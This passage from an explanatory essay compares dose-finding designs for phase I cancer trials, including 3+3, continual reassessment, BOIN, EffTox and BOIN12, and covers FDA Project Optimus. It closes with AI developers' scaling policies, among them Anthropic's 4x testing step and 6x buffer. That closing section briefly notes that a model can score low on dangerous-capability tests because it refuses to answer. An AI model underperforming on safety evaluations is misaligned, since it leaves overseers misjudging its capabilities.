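In many of these comparisons, statisticians tested a design they had proposed themselves, as Liu and colleagues did with i3+3 and Liao and colleagues did with their hybrid. *BE-BOIN* (2026), which presents a version of BOIN for side effects that appear late, reports that this version found the MTD in 55 percent of trials on average, against 52 percent for a matching version of the continual reassessment method. When the MTD was the highest dose, however, the continual reassessment version found it in 87 percent of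 trials, against 68 percent for the BOIN version, so a paper with more scenarios of that kind could have reported a different winner. But averaged over all the scenarios, the continual reassessment version gave 3.9 more patients per trial a dose above the MTD.

### Published trials analysed again

Doctors who distrust simulations want to know whether a newer design would have changed the result of a real trial. Liao and colleagues describe an antibody trial with an upper limit of 33 percent for the DLT rate. One of five patients had a DLT at the fifth dose level and two of six did at the sixth. The 3+3 rule selects the fifth level, BOIN and mTPI stay at the sixth, and Bayesian logistic regression recommends a new dose between the two. Liao and colleagues call the sixth level too toxic, but its estimated DLT rate was 35.5 percent, and six patients are too few to distinguish that from 33 percent.

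Silva, Yap and colleagues (2021) examined the question in a larger group of trials in *Would the Recommended Dose Have Been Different Using Novel Dose-Finding Designs?* They drew 60 published rule-based trials at random and kept the 22 that followed 3+3, had at least three doses, reported their DLT counts and named an MTD. They then applied the continual reassessment method and BOIN's final selection step to those trials' results. The counts below come from their list of trials.

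| Design and target | Higher dose than published | Same dose | Lower dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual reassessment, 25% | 9 | 12 | 1 |
| Continual reassessment, 30% | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| BOIN, 25% | 8 | 14 | 0 |
| BOIN, 30% | 9 | 13 | 0 |

At a target of 25 percent, the recommended dose would have changed in 10 of the 22 trials with the continual reassessment method and in 8 with BOIN. Nearly all the changes were to one level higher, as expected from the simulations.

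Raising the target by 5 percentage points changed the dose selected by the continual reassessment method in nine trials. Some of the new choices are hard to defend. In a trial of the drug AZD4877, the method selected a dose at which both patients treated had had DLTs, because nobody at the lower doses had had any. Silva and colleagues recommend a target of 25 percent for this method because a target of 30 percent leads to overly toxic doses being selected more often.

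A trial of the drug E7820 shows a typical disagreement. None of four patients had a DLT at the fifth dose, and two of six did at the sixth. The 3+3 rule selected the fifth dose as the MTD. Both newer designs chose the sixth, because its observed DLT rate of 33 percent was closer to the 25 percent target than the fifth dose's rate of zero. Thirteen more patients later received the fifth dose, and one had a DLT. The total of one DLT in 17 patients suggests that the rate at the published MTD was well below the target, but it does not show that the sixth dose was safe.

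Applying a new design to old data has a limit because the 3+3 rule had already decided which dose each patient received. Silva and colleagues therefore also reran each trial from the start under the newer designs, 1,000 times per trial. They used the real patients' outcomes where these existed and simulated the rest at the observed DLT rates. With a target DLT rate of 25 percent, the designs usually chose the published dose in 14 of the 22 trials and one dose level higher in the other 8. About half the outcomes were simulated for the continual reassessment method and about a quarter for BOIN.

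Neither analysis can show that the higher dose was right, because nobody knows the true MTD. Silva and colleagues could not check most of the published MTDs against later trials or approved doses, because many of the 22 trials were not followed by a successful later trial. The sample leaves out trials that never reached an MTD, so the figure of about 40 percent does not apply to phase I trials in general. Silva and colleagues found that 3+3 can be about as efficient as the alternatives in trials with only three doses.

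### How few patients can change the answer

Small patient numbers explain many of these disagreements. In 5 of the 22 trials, the investigators stopped after exactly two DLTs in six patients. With one fewer DLT, the 3+3 rule would have cleared the dose, so one patient's reaction decided the published MTD. In all five trials, both newer designs gave that reaction less weight and chose the dose that 3+3 had rejected.

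Statisticians who study larger trials measure this problem with a fragility index, the number of patients whose outcomes would have to change before a statistically significant result stopped being significant. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of Oncology Dose-Finding Trials Using the Modified Fragility Index*, adapted it to phase I. They leave the real outcomes alone and add imaginary patients at the MTD:

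1. Add one patient, first without a DLT and then with one, and recalculate the MTD each time.
2. If either result changes the MTD, the index is 1.
3. If neither does, add a second patient and try zero, one and two DLTs.
4. Continue until some result changes the MTD. The index is the number of patients added.

A trial of selumetinib in children had an index of 1. Two of 12 patients had a DLT at 20 mg per square metre, one of six at 25 mg and two of six at 30 mg. The observed rates at 25 and 30 mg, 17 and 33 percent, are equally far from a target of 25 percent, so the DLT counts alone could not separate the two doses. The investigators chose 25 mg for other reasons, including how well the tumours responded. One more patient at 25 mg without a DLT would move the MTD up to 30 mg under BOIN, and at the observed rate the chance that the next patient has no DLT is 83 percent.

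In a trial of the drug AUY922, by contrast, 3 of 24 patients had a DLT at 70 mg per square metre and the index was 10, so the MTD would change only if all ten added patients had DLTs. At the observed rate, the chance of that is about one in a billion. The 70 mg dose was also the highest tested, so extra patients could only have moved the MTD down.

Shi and colleagues suggest that an index above 3 or 5 might count as robust, but say researchers would first have to calculate it for many past trials. The index also depends on the design used to recalculate the MTD. For a trial of the drug MK-2206, it was 18 with mTPI, 11 with BOIN, 10 with the continual reassessment method and 5 with overdose control.

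A dose can have a high index and still be far from the target. In the MK-2206 trial, the DLT rate at the chosen dose of 60 mg was about one in 20, far below any usual target. The result was stable because all three patients at the next dose, 75 mg, had DLTs, and no number of good results at 60 mg could outweigh that.

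## How much harm to accept per step, and designs that also count benefit

Most of the designs so far require investigators to set a target toxicity rate before the trial starts, and the 3+3 rule implies one. To choose the target, doctors have to weigh what patients could gain against the harm a DLT would do them, and simulations can't replace that judgment.

### Where the target comes from

Cancer trials can accept DLTs in 20 to 35 percent of patients because most of these patients are likely to die of their disease and have no good treatment left. Doctors accept more when the outlook is worse. Thall, Cook and Estey (2006), in *Adaptive Dose Selection Using Efficacy-Toxicity Trade-Offs*, describe a trial in acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, for patients who had relapsed within a year or had never responded to treatment. With standard chemotherapy, these patients had about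 a 10 percent chance of remission and typically lived another six to nine months. The investigators accepted a toxicity rate of up to 50 percent, counting only death and life-threatening symptoms as toxicity.

A target rate also means little until doctors have defined a DLT. Chemotherapy for leukaemia has to attack the bone marrow, so doctors expect infections from low white blood cell counts. They would not accept the same rate of infection in patients with lung or breast cancer. The leukaemia investigators also left grade 4 toxicity without symptoms out of their DLT definition, because in their experience it did not reliably lead to illness later.

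The table compares this trial with three others. *Dose-Finding Based on Efficacy–Toxicity Trade-Offs* (Thall and Cook, 2004) describes two of them, one in stroke and one in graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted immune cells attack the patient's organs. The third tested esmolol, a drug that slows the heart, after severe brain injury.

| Patients | What counted as toxicity | Highest acceptable rate |
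|---|---|---|
| Relapsed leukaemia | Death or life-threatening symptoms | 50% |
| Graft-versus-host disease | Death or an infection that antibiotics could not clear | 40% |
| Stroke | Bleeding in the brain with symptoms, another severe reaction, or death within 48 hours | 10% |
| Severe brain injury | Blood pressure in the brain too low to continue the drug, or another serious reaction that required stopping it | 10% |

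Patients with a stroke or brain injury are also gravely ill, but many can recover, so they may lose much more from a severe side effect.

Thomas, Hayes and colleagues (2023) explain in *Early Intravenous Beta-Blockade with Esmolol in Adults with Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* that they were cautious because nobody knew how much the drug would help, and low blood pressure after a brain injury can do severe further damage. Doctors deciding how much harm to accept have to ask whether that harm is reversible. Esmolol wears off fast, with half of it gone from the body in about nine minutes, but stopping the drug cannot restore brain tissue that has already died.

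Thomas, Hayes and colleagues (2024) reported the results under the same title. They used the continual reassessment method and treated 16 patients at three dose levels. One patient had a DLT, at level 3. The model estimated a DLT rate of 7 percent at level 2 and 11 percent at level 3, and the investigators chose level 2 because they wanted the highest dose with an estimated rate below 10 percent. Under the usual rule of choosing the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target, they would have chosen level 3.

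The 7 percent is based on data from only 12 patients, six at level 1 and six at level 2, none of whom had a DLT. Even if all 12 had received level 2, the 95 percent upper bound on its DLT rate would be 22 percent.

Healthy volunteers cannot benefit from a drug for a disease they don't have, so the argument for accepting a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) in one cancer patient in four does not justify accepting any serious toxicity in volunteers. The disastrous trials of TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474 both enrolled healthy volunteers.

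### What a lower target does to the dose

The invented drug with doses of 10, 20, 33, 50 and 70 mg has true DLT rates of 3, 8, 15, 25 and 45 percent. This example adds a 60 mg dose with a rate of 34 percent. The table shows which dose has the DLT rate closest to each target, and how hard it is to notice a dose with twice the target rate.

| Target | Dose closest to it | Chance that 3 patients have no DLT at a dose with twice the target rate | Patients needed to tell the two rates apart |
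|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 mg | 51% | about 80 |
| 25% | 50 mg | 13% | about 23 |
| 33% | 60 mg | 4% | about 13 |

Lowering the target from 25 to 10 percent cuts the dose by more than half. The last column is approximate and allows a one in ten chance of error in each direction. With a 10 percent target, a cohort of three will miss a doubling of the risk about half the time, and detecting it reliably would take more patients than most phase I trials enrol. The stroke trial planned for up to 72 patients and the graft-versus-host trial for 36, though toxicity limits were not the only difference between them.

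A low target requires extra patients only because the people who set it care about small differences. Distinguishing a 25 percent rate of harm from 35 percent takes about 135 patients, more than distinguishing 10 percent from 20 percent. But doctors who accept 25 percent may not mind much if the true rate is 35 percent, whereas doctors who set a limit of 10 percent would regard 20 percent as a serious failure.

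### Who takes risks for whom

A patient with advanced cancer may accept a one in four chance of a DLT because the same dose offers the best hope of shrinking the tumour. But the hope of personal benefit does not justify all the risk in a trial, because the first patients at a new dose face more uncertainty than later ones, and their DLTs show doctors where to stop.

One defence of asking early patients to take this extra risk is that far more people benefit. A phase I trial may treat 25 patients, but hundreds will receive its recommended dose in later trials, and many more if regulators approve the drug. A second defence is that patients who did not know whether they would join first or last might well prefer the design with the best results over the whole trial. An example is Bartroff and Lai's rollout design, which accepts slightly more risk for some patients to improve the doses of later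 ones.

However, real patients can find out where they come in the order of a trial. A person who joins the first cohort at a new dose knows that nobody has taken it before, and the doctor has a duty to that person. The continual reassessment method is consistent with that duty, because later patients benefit from earlier patients' results, but doctors don't give anyone a worse dose just to gain information.

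Consent can make the extra risk acceptable, provided patients understand what they are agreeing to. Thall and colleagues point out that people enter phase I trials hoping for a remission, not simply to avoid toxicity. A patient who overestimates the chance of remission has not really agreed to take a risk for others. The esmolol patients could not consent beforehand because their injuries had left them unable to decide. Doctors enrolled them under an emergency waiver and sought consent once they recovered, but patients who then withdrew could not remove results that had already helped set someone else's dose. The case for a low target is strongest when people have had no say, as is true of most people whom an AI training run could harm.

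Slow escalation can also disadvantage early patients, because they receive weak doses. Whether it does depends on how much more a higher dose would help them.

### When the highest tolerable dose is not the best

With newer drugs, benefit often doesn't keep rising with dose. For example, a drug that blocks one protein can do little more once it has blocked nearly all of that protein. According to *Challenges and Innovations in Phase I Dose-Finding Designs for Molecularly Targeted Agents*, lower doses of targeted drugs and immunotherapies have in many cases worked about as well as higher ones.

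If the benefit levels off below the MTD, patients who receive the MTD have more side effects without more benefit. Many statisticians therefore look for the optimal biological dose, as regulators now encourage. *Statistical Operating Characteristics of Current Early Phase Dose Finding Designs* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the dose that best balances toxicity and efficacy among those acceptable on both. Some designs instead choose the most effective dose with acceptable toxicity. If two doses are equally good, the less toxic one is chosen.

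### The trade-off curve of Thall and Cook

Thall and Cook published an influential design of this kind, known as EffTox. In the graft-versus-host trial, which tested the drug pentostatin, it worked as follows:

1. Doctors set the lowest acceptable response rate, 20 percent, and the highest acceptable toxicity rate, 40 percent.
2. They name three pairs of rates that they consider equally desirable. They chose a 15 percent response rate with no toxicity, 25 percent with 30 percent toxicity, and a certain response with 60 percent toxicity.
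3. Statisticians draw a curve through the three pairs. Every pair of rates on the curve counts as equally good.
4. After each cohort, a model estimates the response and toxicity rates at every dose. The response rate can rise and then fall as the dose increases.
5. The investigators exclude a dose if the model puts at least a 90 percent probability on its response rate being too low, or on its toxicity rate being too high. The next untried dose only has to pass the toxicity test.
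6. For each remaining dose, statisticians draw a straight line from its estimated pair of rates to the ideal, which is a certain response with no toxicity. They note where the line crosses the curve and calculate

   desirability = (distance from the crossing point to the ideal) / (distance from the dose's pair to the ideal) − 1.

7. The next cohort receives the most desirable dose, without skipping an untried one on the way up.

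A dose on the curve has a desirability of zero. A dose half as far from the ideal as the crossing point has a desirability of 1, and a dose farther away than the crossing point has a negative desirability.

The 90 percent threshold in step 5 lets a dose stay in the trial even when it is probably too toxic. Thall and colleagues explain that if investigators had to be 90 percent sure a dose was acceptable, almost every trial would quickly run out of doses.

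Thall and Cook simulated the pentostatin trial with a drug whose effect peaks at the second dose.

| Dose (mg per square metre) | True response rate | True toxicity rate | Trials that chose it | Average number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 5% | 5% | 5.8 |
| 0.50 | 65% | 15% | 81% | 21.0 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 42% | 13% | 7.8 |
| 1.00 | 5% | 65% | under 1% | 1.3 |

A design that aimed for 40 percent toxicity would look for the 0.75 mg dose, which is nearly three times as toxic as the 0.50 mg dose and helps fewer patients.

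The rule for untried doses makes a large difference to which dose a trial chooses. An earlier method by Thall and Russell required a dose to look effective enough before anyone received it. In one simulated version of the stroke trial, response rose from 5 to 80 percent over five doses while toxicity stayed at 5 percent or below. The earlier method chose the top dose in 9 percent of trials and the new design chose it in 93 percent, partly because the new design also used a more flexible model. But the new design was also more likely to choose a dose that was too toxic. When the top dose had a toxicity rate of 20 percent, twice the limit, the new design chose it in 16 percent of trials and the earlier method in 1 percent.

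#### The curve contains a judgment

A trial using this design can get stuck at a weak dose if the trade-off curve lets toxicity rise only a little in exchange for a large gain in response. Brock, Billingham and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial*, report that the illustrative example in the 2004 paper had this problem. Thall now advises statisticians to choose three points that give a reasonably steep curve, instead of asking doctors which pairs of response and toxicity rates they find equally desirable. This makes the design work better, but it weakens the claim that the curve expresses the doctors' own values.

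Brock and colleagues used a later version of the formula in the Matchpoint trial, which tested the drug ponatinib with chemotherapy in an advanced form of leukaemia:

desirability = 1 − [((1 − E) / 0.60)ᵖ + (T / 0.70)ᵖ]^(1/p)

Here E is the response rate, T is the toxicity rate and p is 2.07. The 0.60 is 1 minus 0.40, the response rate required if toxicity were impossible. The 0.70 is the toxicity rate the doctors would allow if a response were certain.

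Before the trial, the doctors guessed a response rate of 50 percent and a toxicity rate of 10 percent at 30 mg, and rates of 60 and 25 percent at 45 mg. The formula gives desirabilities of 0.16 and 0.25, so 45 mg looks better. It remains the more desirable dose until its toxicity rate reaches about 37 percent. The Matchpoint curve therefore allows up to 27 more patients in 100 to have a severe toxicity in exchange for 10 more with a response.

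Matchpoint also planned to start at 30 mg, the third of four doses. Patients with this disease die quickly without effective treatment, and the doctors expected the lower doses to be too weak.

Thall and colleagues give a more extreme example, with invented results for the leukaemia trial. Two of the first three patients, at level 2, had severe toxicity, but both went into remission. At level 1, one of three had toxicity and none responded. A 3+3 trial could not have gone higher after that. The new design moved up to level 3 and then level 4, where five of six patients responded but all six died or had life-threatening symptoms. The design selected level 3, with an estimated response rate of 58 percent and a toxicity rate of 36 percent, and still ranked level 4 second.

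### Scoring each patient's outcome with BOIN12

BOIN12, which Lin and colleagues published in 2020 as an extension of BOIN, needs no curve. Doctors give a score to each of the four possible outcomes for a patient. Sun and colleagues report the recommended scores:

| | Response | No response |
|---|---|---|
| No DLT | 100 | 40 |
| DLT | 60 | 0 |

With these scores, the average at a dose is

score = 40 × (1 − DLT rate) + 60 × response rate.

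Ten more responses per 100 patients add 6 points, and ten more DLTs subtract 4. Doctors who use these scores therefore accept at most 15 more DLTs for ten more responses, about half as many as the Matchpoint curve allows in the example above.

The table applies the formula to the invented drug, leaving out the 60 mg dose. In one case the response rate levels off after 33 mg, and in the other it keeps rising.

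| Dose | DLT rate | Response rate, levelling off | Score | Response rate, still rising | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 3% | 10% | 45 | 10% | 45 |
| 20 mg | 8% | 25% | 52 | 25% | 52 |
| 33 mg | 15% | 40% | 58 | 40% | 58 |
| 50 mg (the MTD) | 25% | 42% | 55 | 55% | 63 |
| 70 mg | 45% | 42% | 47 | 65% | 61 |

If the response rate levels off, moving from 33 to 50 mg subtracts 4 points for added toxicity and adds only about 1 for added responses, so 33 mg is the best dose. If the response rate keeps rising, the same step adds 9 points, and the best dose is 50 mg, the MTD. A design based only on DLTs would recommend 50 mg in both cases.

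As in BOIN, investigators move down a level if the DLT rate at the current dose is at or above the upper boundary. If it is at or below the lower boundary, they choose between the current dose and its two neighbours. If it is between the boundaries, they choose from the same doses but can move up only if fewer than six patients have received the current dose. To rank the candidates, they use a table to look up the probability that each dose's score exceeds a benchmark. This ranking accounts for how many patients have received each dose, whereas Thall and Cook rank doses by their average estimates alone.

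To keep a trial from settling on a dose too early, BOIN12 also moves up to an untried dose once nine patients have received the current one, provided the current dose's DLT rate is below the upper boundary. At the end, investigators choose the dose with the highest score among those with acceptable toxicity.

Sun and colleagues also discuss a real trial of a cell therapy for multiple myeloma. The four doses had observed DLT rates of 0, 17, 33 and 67 percent and response rates of 33, 75, 95 and 100 percent. BOIN12's formula gives scores of about 60, 78, 84 and 73, so the third dose looks best. But the investigators had treated only 21 patients during escalation, too few to rule out the second dose, so they took both the second and third doses into the next stage.

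### How the designs compare

Sun and colleagues simulated BOIN12 and six other designs that count benefit. BOIN-ET, STEIN and UBI extend BOIN, as BOIN12 does, while uTPI, PRINTE and TEPI-2 build on the mTPI design. Each trial had four doses and up to 30 patients. A dose was acceptable if its DLT rate was at most 35 percent and its response rate at least 25 percent. The table gives the results for drugs whose response rate rises with dose and then levels off, except for the last column, which comes from separate simulations in which no dose was acceptable.

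| Design | Trials that found the best dose | Average number of patients given a dose with a DLT rate above 45% | Trials that correctly chose no dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEIN | 74% | 2.2 | 30% |
| uTPI | 70% | 2.3 | 42% |
| PRINTE | 70% | 2.5 | 55% |
| TEPI-2 | 70% | 4.4 | 47% |
| BOIN12 | 68% | 3.2 | 39% |
| BOIN-ET | 67% | 2.7 | 23% |
| UBI | 67% | 4.5 | 47% |

The designs find the best dose about equally often, but they differ much more in how often they recommend a dose when none is good. In that case, BOIN-ET recommended one in about three-quarters of trials, and even PRINTE did so in almost half, which would give patients in the next trial a drug that is too toxic or too weak. This happened partly because investigators dropped a dose for weakness only if there was more than an 80 percent probability that its response rate was too low.

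When the response rate was the same at every dose, the lowest dose was always the best, and UBI found it most often, in 79 percent of trials. UBI tends to err toward lower doses, which helped it here.

The comparison also leaves out the hardest disagreements, because the seven designs define the best dose differently and Sun and colleagues redrew the true rates until all of them agreed on it. In another comparison, Haolun Shi, Ruitao Lin and Xiaolei Lin judged every design by the outcome scores, and BOIN12 and uTPI, the two designs built on those scores, came out ahead. Doctors therefore have to decide how much toxicity a response is worth before they can use such rankings.

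All these designs depend on measuring benefit quickly. Matchpoint could assess both response and toxicity within eight weeks, but many tumours take longer to shrink. *Using circulating tumor DNA as a novel biomarker of efficacy* proposes a version of EffTox that measures benefit by traces of tumour DNA in the blood. An early response is also an imperfect guide to what patients want, because it may not last. Thall and colleagues note that standard chemotherapy puts most patients with newly diagnosed acute myeloid leukaemia into remission, but that the remissions last about nine months on average.

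## Why most cancer trials still use 3+3, and what regulators now ask for

Most cancer trials still use the 3+3 rule, although statisticians have had alternatives since 1990. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) covers 722 papers on the methods of early cancer trials that appeared between 1990 and September 2025. About 68 percent of the papers proposed a new design. Of those designs, more than 60 percent were model-based and fewer than 10 percent were rules like 3+3.

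### How often trials use each design

Li and colleagues cite three earlier reviews and add their own count of trials from 2020 to 2022.

| Period | Share of phase I trials with a newer design |
|---|---|
| 1991–2006 | 1.6% (model-based or model-assisted) |
| 2008–2014 | 5.4% (model-based) |
| 2014–2019 | 7% (model-based) and 1% (model-assisted) |
| 2020–2022 | about 10% (model-based) |

Their review covered 256 trials, of which 218 included dose escalation. Of those 218, 74 percent used 3+3, compared with 88 percent in the review before theirs. They may have undercounted the newer designs slightly, because they put mTPI in an "other" category along with trials with no described method. Their figures also lag behind current practice, since investigators choose a design years before they publish results.

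A newer count, covering 367 phase I cancer trials from 2021 to 2024, gave quite different results. Vivek Subbiah of the Sarah Cannon Research Institute, which runs many such trials, and his colleagues found that the share with Bayesian designs rose from 48 to 75 percent. OncoDaily's *Impact of FDA Project Optimus Guidance on Design of Early-Phase Clinical Trials* reproduces his post on the findings.

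They read protocols, the plans investigators write before a trial, so they picked up new trials much earlier than Li and colleagues could. According to Riviere and colleagues, the protocols all came from company-sponsored trials. That may matter less than it seems, because Li and colleagues found no significant difference between the designs of company and academic trials. The protocols that reach one research network may also be unusual.

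Lopez-Rey, Carot-Sans and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Bayesian approaches in oncology clinical trials*, searched ClinicalTrials.gov and the published literature and found no such surge. Of the 84,850 cancer trials registered between 2004 and 2024, only 640 used Bayesian methods, 317 of them for dose finding. The share using Bayesian methods has been roughly flat since 2012. But the 84,850 trials include every phase, and the search terms covered BOIN and Bayesian logistic regression but not the continual reassessment method, so these figures are weak evidence about phase I alone.

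It seems that 3+3 was still the usual design in trials published up to 2022, and that many companies have since moved away from it. Wakayama and colleagues still called rules of this kind the mainstream method in 2025.

### Why doctors keep the rule

Li and colleagues list four practical obstacles to model-based designs: too little time, too few statisticians, too little funding and too few published examples. A team using the continual reassessment method has to choose a skeleton and a prior and simulate the design before the first patient joins, while a team using 3+3 can copy a paragraph from its last protocol.

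Expertise is also concentrated in a few places. The M.D. Anderson Cancer Center sponsored 79 of the 402 Bayesian trials that Lopez-Rey and colleagues classed as phase 1 or phase 1/2, or about one in five. It also publishes much of the free software for the newer designs.

Lack of software is a weaker reason to keep using 3+3 than it used to be. *Designing and evaluating dose-escalation studies made easy* (Pallmann, Wan and colleagues, 2019) presents MoDEsT, a free web program that fits a two-parameter logistic curve. Doctors set the prior indirectly, by saying how many DLTs they would expect among a few imaginary patients at the lowest dose and a few at the highest. In one example they expect 0.3 DLTs in three patients at the lowest dose and 1.5 in three at the highest, or rates of 10 and 50 percent. The program gives each guess the weight of three real patients. Such software can disappear,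 though. The only earlier program for this method that Pallmann and colleagues knew of, Bayesian ADEPT, had been defunct for several years.

Many doctors see model-based designs as a black box, according to both Li and colleagues and Pallmann and colleagues. Pallmann and colleagues reject the description, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But the doctors have some reason to be uneasy, because a doctor who had read only the skeleton and the prior could hardly have foreseen the jump to the highest dose in the leukaemia trial by Lévy and colleagues.

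Pallmann and colleagues stress that clinical judgement always determines the dose, whatever the design recommends, as it did in the leukaemia trial. Doctors therefore have less reason to fear that they cannot overrule a model.

BOIN removes most of these obstacles because doctors can read its decisions from a printed table. But it appeared only in 2015, which helps explain why model-assisted designs made up only 1 percent of the trials in the 2014 to 2019 review.

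#### What the rule's defenders can claim

Li and colleagues conclude that 3+3 has "functioned well in the real world". The claim can't be tested with their data, because nobody knows the true MTDs. But 48 percent of the escalations they studied never reached an MTD, which helps explain why doctors are content with the rule.

Suppose a trial plans five doses of a drug, and each causes DLTs in only 5 percent of patients. A 3+3 design clears all five doses 87 percent of the time, usually with three patients per dose. A BOIN design with the same cohorts would escalate no faster, and neither would the continual reassessment method if it skipped no doses. The choice of design hardly matters for such drugs, so doctors who mostly test them have little reason to learn a new one. They would notice the faults of 3+3 only with a drug that becomes toxic within the planned doses.

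The other main defences are that anyone can check every decision in advance and that the rule usually errs towards too low a dose. Both depend on investigators following the rule.

### The quercetin trial

Ferry and colleagues tested quercetin, a plant compound, in patients with solid tumours whom standard treatments could no longer help. They planned nine doses, from 60 to 1,700 mg per square metre, and were willing to accept kidney toxicity in 20 percent of patients. They treated 52 patients in 18 cohorts, using a 3+3-type design. Pallmann and colleagues reanalysed the trial and listed its departures from the 3+3 rule.

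| What the investigators did | What 3+3 requires |
|---|---|
| Gave cohort 8 a dose of 1,400 mg after a DLT in cohort 7 at 945 mg | Three more patients at 945 mg |
| Gave cohort 12 the same 1,400 mg after DLTs in both cohort 10 and cohort 11 at that dose | No more patients at 1,400 mg |
| Lowered the dose to 945 mg for cohort 13 after cohort 12 had no DLTs | No reduction after a good result |
| Raised the dose to 945 mg for cohort 18 after a DLT in cohort 17 at 630 mg | Three more patients at 630 mg |
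| Treated four patients in cohort 12 and two in each of cohorts 16, 17 and 18 | Three patients in every cohort |

The investigators may have had good clinical reasons for each of these choices. A count of DLTs leaves out much of what a doctor sees at the bedside, and some patients may have dropped out before their results counted. But statisticians calculate the probabilities for 3+3 by assuming that a trial follows the rule, so nobody can use them to say how safe this trial was or how likely it was to find the right dose.

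Model-based designs handle departures from the plan better than 3+3 does. The model needs only the number of patients and DLTs at each dose, so it works as easily with cohorts of two or four as with cohorts of three. It can also use results from a dose that doctors chose over the one the model recommended. Pallmann and colleagues therefore see flexibility as an advantage of model-based designs, although doctors often give a lack of it as a reason for avoiding them.

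This is a single trial, and an unusually long one, so it cannot show how often investigators depart from the rule.

### What the FDA objects to

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched Project Optimus in 2021 to change how companies choose doses of cancer drugs. The FDA objects to making the MTD the goal, and that objection applies to the continual reassessment method and BOIN as much as to 3+3. Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, points out that a design that uses only toxicity data cannot identify the dose with the best balance of benefit and harm.

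On its *Project Optimus* web page, the FDA argues that companies that choose doses of newer, targeted drugs with a method from the chemotherapy era know too little about those doses when they begin the trials meant to support approval. Patients may then suffer more side effects for no extra benefit, or stop taking a drug that was helping them. Some of these side effects may be permanent and rule out later treatments.

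Shah (2023), one of the project's leaders, describes the traditional approach as treating few patients at each dose, watching them for a short time and concentrating on DLTs. The short observation period matters more with newer drugs, because patients often take them for longer. Suppose that each month a drug causes a serious side effect in 5 percent of the patients who have not yet had it. A cohort of three watched for one month would show no cases 86 percent of the time, yet 46 percent of patients would have had the side effect after a year.

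The standard example is sotorasib, a lung cancer drug. The FDA approved it in 2021 at 960 mg a day but required its maker to compare that dose with 240 mg, so the comparison took place after doctors had begun prescribing the higher dose. Three FDA officials titled their 2024 paper on the drug *The Retrofit*. The FDA also lowered ceritinib's dose only after approving it. The trade publication Pink Sheet reports, in *Premarket Dose Optimization Precedent in Oncology Likely Not Available Yet*, that the aim now is to have the right dosage "at the time of drug approval".

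Regulators had asked for this kind of evidence long before 2021, in a 1994 international guideline on dose-response information for drug approval. According to an interviewee in Precision Oncology News' *FDA Guiding Industry to Optimize Cancer Drug Dosing in Precision Oncology Era*, cancer drugs got "a pass" because patients needed them quickly and people wrongly believed that higher doses were better.

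### What the FDA asks of companies

The FDA published a draft of its advice on cancer drug doses in January 2023 and the final version in August 2024. The advice is not binding. As Riviere and colleagues summarise it, the FDA recommends that companies:

- measure drug levels in the body and the drug's biological effects throughout development, and relate both to benefit and harm;
- compare several doses, preferably by assigning patients to them at random;
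- look beyond DLTs to late and persistent milder side effects, to how often patients reduce, interrupt or stop treatment, and to patients' own reports;
- make tablets or vials in strengths that allow them to test the doses properly;
- reconsider the dose when they test the drug in another disease or with other drugs.

Companies can get more information from the escalation itself by adding backfill cohorts, groups of extra patients who receive a lower dose that already looks safe while other patients test higher ones. In *BE-BOIN*, for example, investigators open a dose to backfill once it has also shown some sign of working against the cancer.

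Random assignment makes a fair comparison possible, because patients who join a trial early may differ from those who join later, but a small comparison is still imprecise. The invented drug has true DLT rates of 15 percent at 33 mg and 25 percent at 50 mg. With 30 patients at each dose, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference is about 20 percentage points, twice the true difference. A company would still learn far more than from the three or six patients per dose in a 3+3 trial, but it could reliably detect only large differences.

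It is unclear how far companies have followed the advice. Subbiah reports that 30 percent of the 367 protocols included a dose-optimisation plan. His colleague Deepak Bhamidipati, in Targeted Oncology's *FDA's Project Optimus Drives Increased Dose Optimization in Early Trials* (2025), says the share rose from under 20 percent in 2021 to the vast majority in 2024. If each year contributed a similar number of protocols, both statements could be true only if the share barely rose before 2024. The rise in Bayesian designs is not proof of the FDA's influence either, since nearly half of the 2021 protocols already used them and a Bayesian design may still aim for the MTD.

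### BOIN's official status

The FDA reviewed BOIN for phase I dose-finding trials in cancer and gave it "fit for purpose" status for that use. A company that proposes BOIN can therefore cite the FDA's review, by Gao and colleagues, instead of defending the statistics from the beginning. The status does not require anyone to use BOIN, and it does not mean the FDA found BOIN better than the continual reassessment method.

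According to Mukherjee, the official status applies only to the standard version of BOIN, in which the three possible DLT rates start out equally likely, and not to BOIN12, which also scores benefit. The design with official status is therefore meant to find the MTD, even though the FDA is urging companies to consider more than the MTD.

In January 2026 the FDA published a draft of *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. Most of it concerns trials that test whether drugs work, but a short passage covers dose finding in cancer. It lists the continual reassessment method, Bayesian logistic regression, BOIN and mTPI as designs for finding the MTD. It adds that other approaches may suit targeted drugs better, and cites Thall and Cook's design and BOIN12. Mukherjee objects that the draft gives no standards for judging those two designs. He proposes that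 companies report how often a design picks the best dose and how often it overdoses patients. He also wants the FDA to state that the usual limit on false claims of benefit is the wrong test for a dose-finding trial. The text was still a draft when his article appeared in November 2026.

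## How AI developers have set the size of a scaling step

AI developers have written their own rules for how far to scale between safety tests, whereas investigators running a cancer trial can pick a published design. The rules appear in voluntary policies that the developers revise themselves. METR, an AI safety non-profit, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.

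### Anthropic's 4x step and 6x buffer

In 2023 Anthropic committed to testing a model for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also committed to testing every three months, because better fine-tuning (extra training after the main run) and better tools can make a model more capable without further scaling.

Anthropic expected thorough tests to be slow because testers would probably have to fine-tune the model first. It counted a model as dangerous if further training costing less than 1 percent of the original run could make it dangerous, and someone who stole the model might well be able to afford that. A model trained to refuse harmful requests could also do badly on a test only because it refused to answer.

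To limit overshoot, Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning below the real danger threshold. It aimed for a 6x buffer, so a model that just triggers the warning would still need about six times its effective compute to reach the threshold.

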